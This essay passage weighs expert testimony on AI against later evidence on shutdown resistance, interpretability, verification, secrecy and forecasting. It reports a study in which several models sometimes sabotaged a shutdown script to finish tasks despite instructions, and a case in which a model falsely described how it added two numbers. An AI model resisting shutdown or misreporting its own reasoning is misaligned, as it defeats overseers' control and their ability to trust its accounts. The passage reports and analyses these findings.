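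The fourth premise, which the witnesses mostly left out, now has some experimental support. Schlatter and colleagues (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models simple tasks and warned them that a script might shut them down before they finished. Several leading models sometimes sabotaged the script to finish the task, even when their instructions told them not to, and in some set-ups this happened up to 97% of the time. Although the rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, and none of the models could have stopped the researchers from shutting them down by other means, this behaviour is much closer to Bostrom's argument than the example of a boat going in circles.

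On this evidence, developers can often fix a failure they can measure. Nobody knows whether the same methods will work on a system that is better than its testers at spotting a test.

Cotton-Barratt also claimed that opacity is "a real obstacle" to holding systems to account. Researchers can now see a little of what happens inside a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how one of Anthropic's models added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school, and they could tell that this explanation was false. But their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

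Nicola Blackwood suggested to Cotton-Barratt that people might not need to understand a system if they could trust a verification process between them and it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a very good example of this. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians can still be confident in the result because Lean checks the proof against an exact statement of the problem, but there is no such statement of what people want from a system that gives medical advice or runs a company.

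Cotton-Barratt also thought that opacity could limit the use of AI. It has not limited use much, since more than a billion people use systems that nobody fully understands. A likely reason is that opacity does little to deter users when nobody holds them accountable. Richard Moyes pointed to this condition when he told MPs that officers might refuse to answer for weapons they could not predict, "as long as we enforce accountability".

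Company secrecy adds to the problem. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. This may well be a good reason, but the redactions leave outsiders, including legislators, relying on METR's word. Cotton-Barratt's point about accountability, which he made about algorithms, holds here too.

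### Forecasts and policy advice

Brockman's better forecasts don't show that Congress should have followed his advice. His advice to measure progress and coordinate internationally also assumes that the measurements would be clear and that governments would agree on how to respond to them. The first assumption is already in doubt. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure. Brockman's forecast is also compatible with opposite policies, since a member who believed that AGI was coming early could have voted for more safety research or for trying to build AGI before China did.

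Advice to prepare for an event can also be good when the event never happens. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent £50 million of harm if human-level AI arrived in the 2020s. If the chance of that is 10%, the precaution prevents £5 million of harm on average, so it is worth taking, and that decision will still have been right if human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2030. Cotton-Barratt's advice to write rules that would cope with much more capable systems should likewise be judged by its expected costs and benefits, given what people knew in 2016.

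The Lords session shows how a confident forecast can lead to bad policy. After Wooldridge said that driverless vehicles might be on the motorways within five years, Lord Levene concluded that the government "should start retraining truck drivers and taxi drivers to do something else". Four years later, Britain was so short of lorry drivers that soldiers had to deliver petrol.
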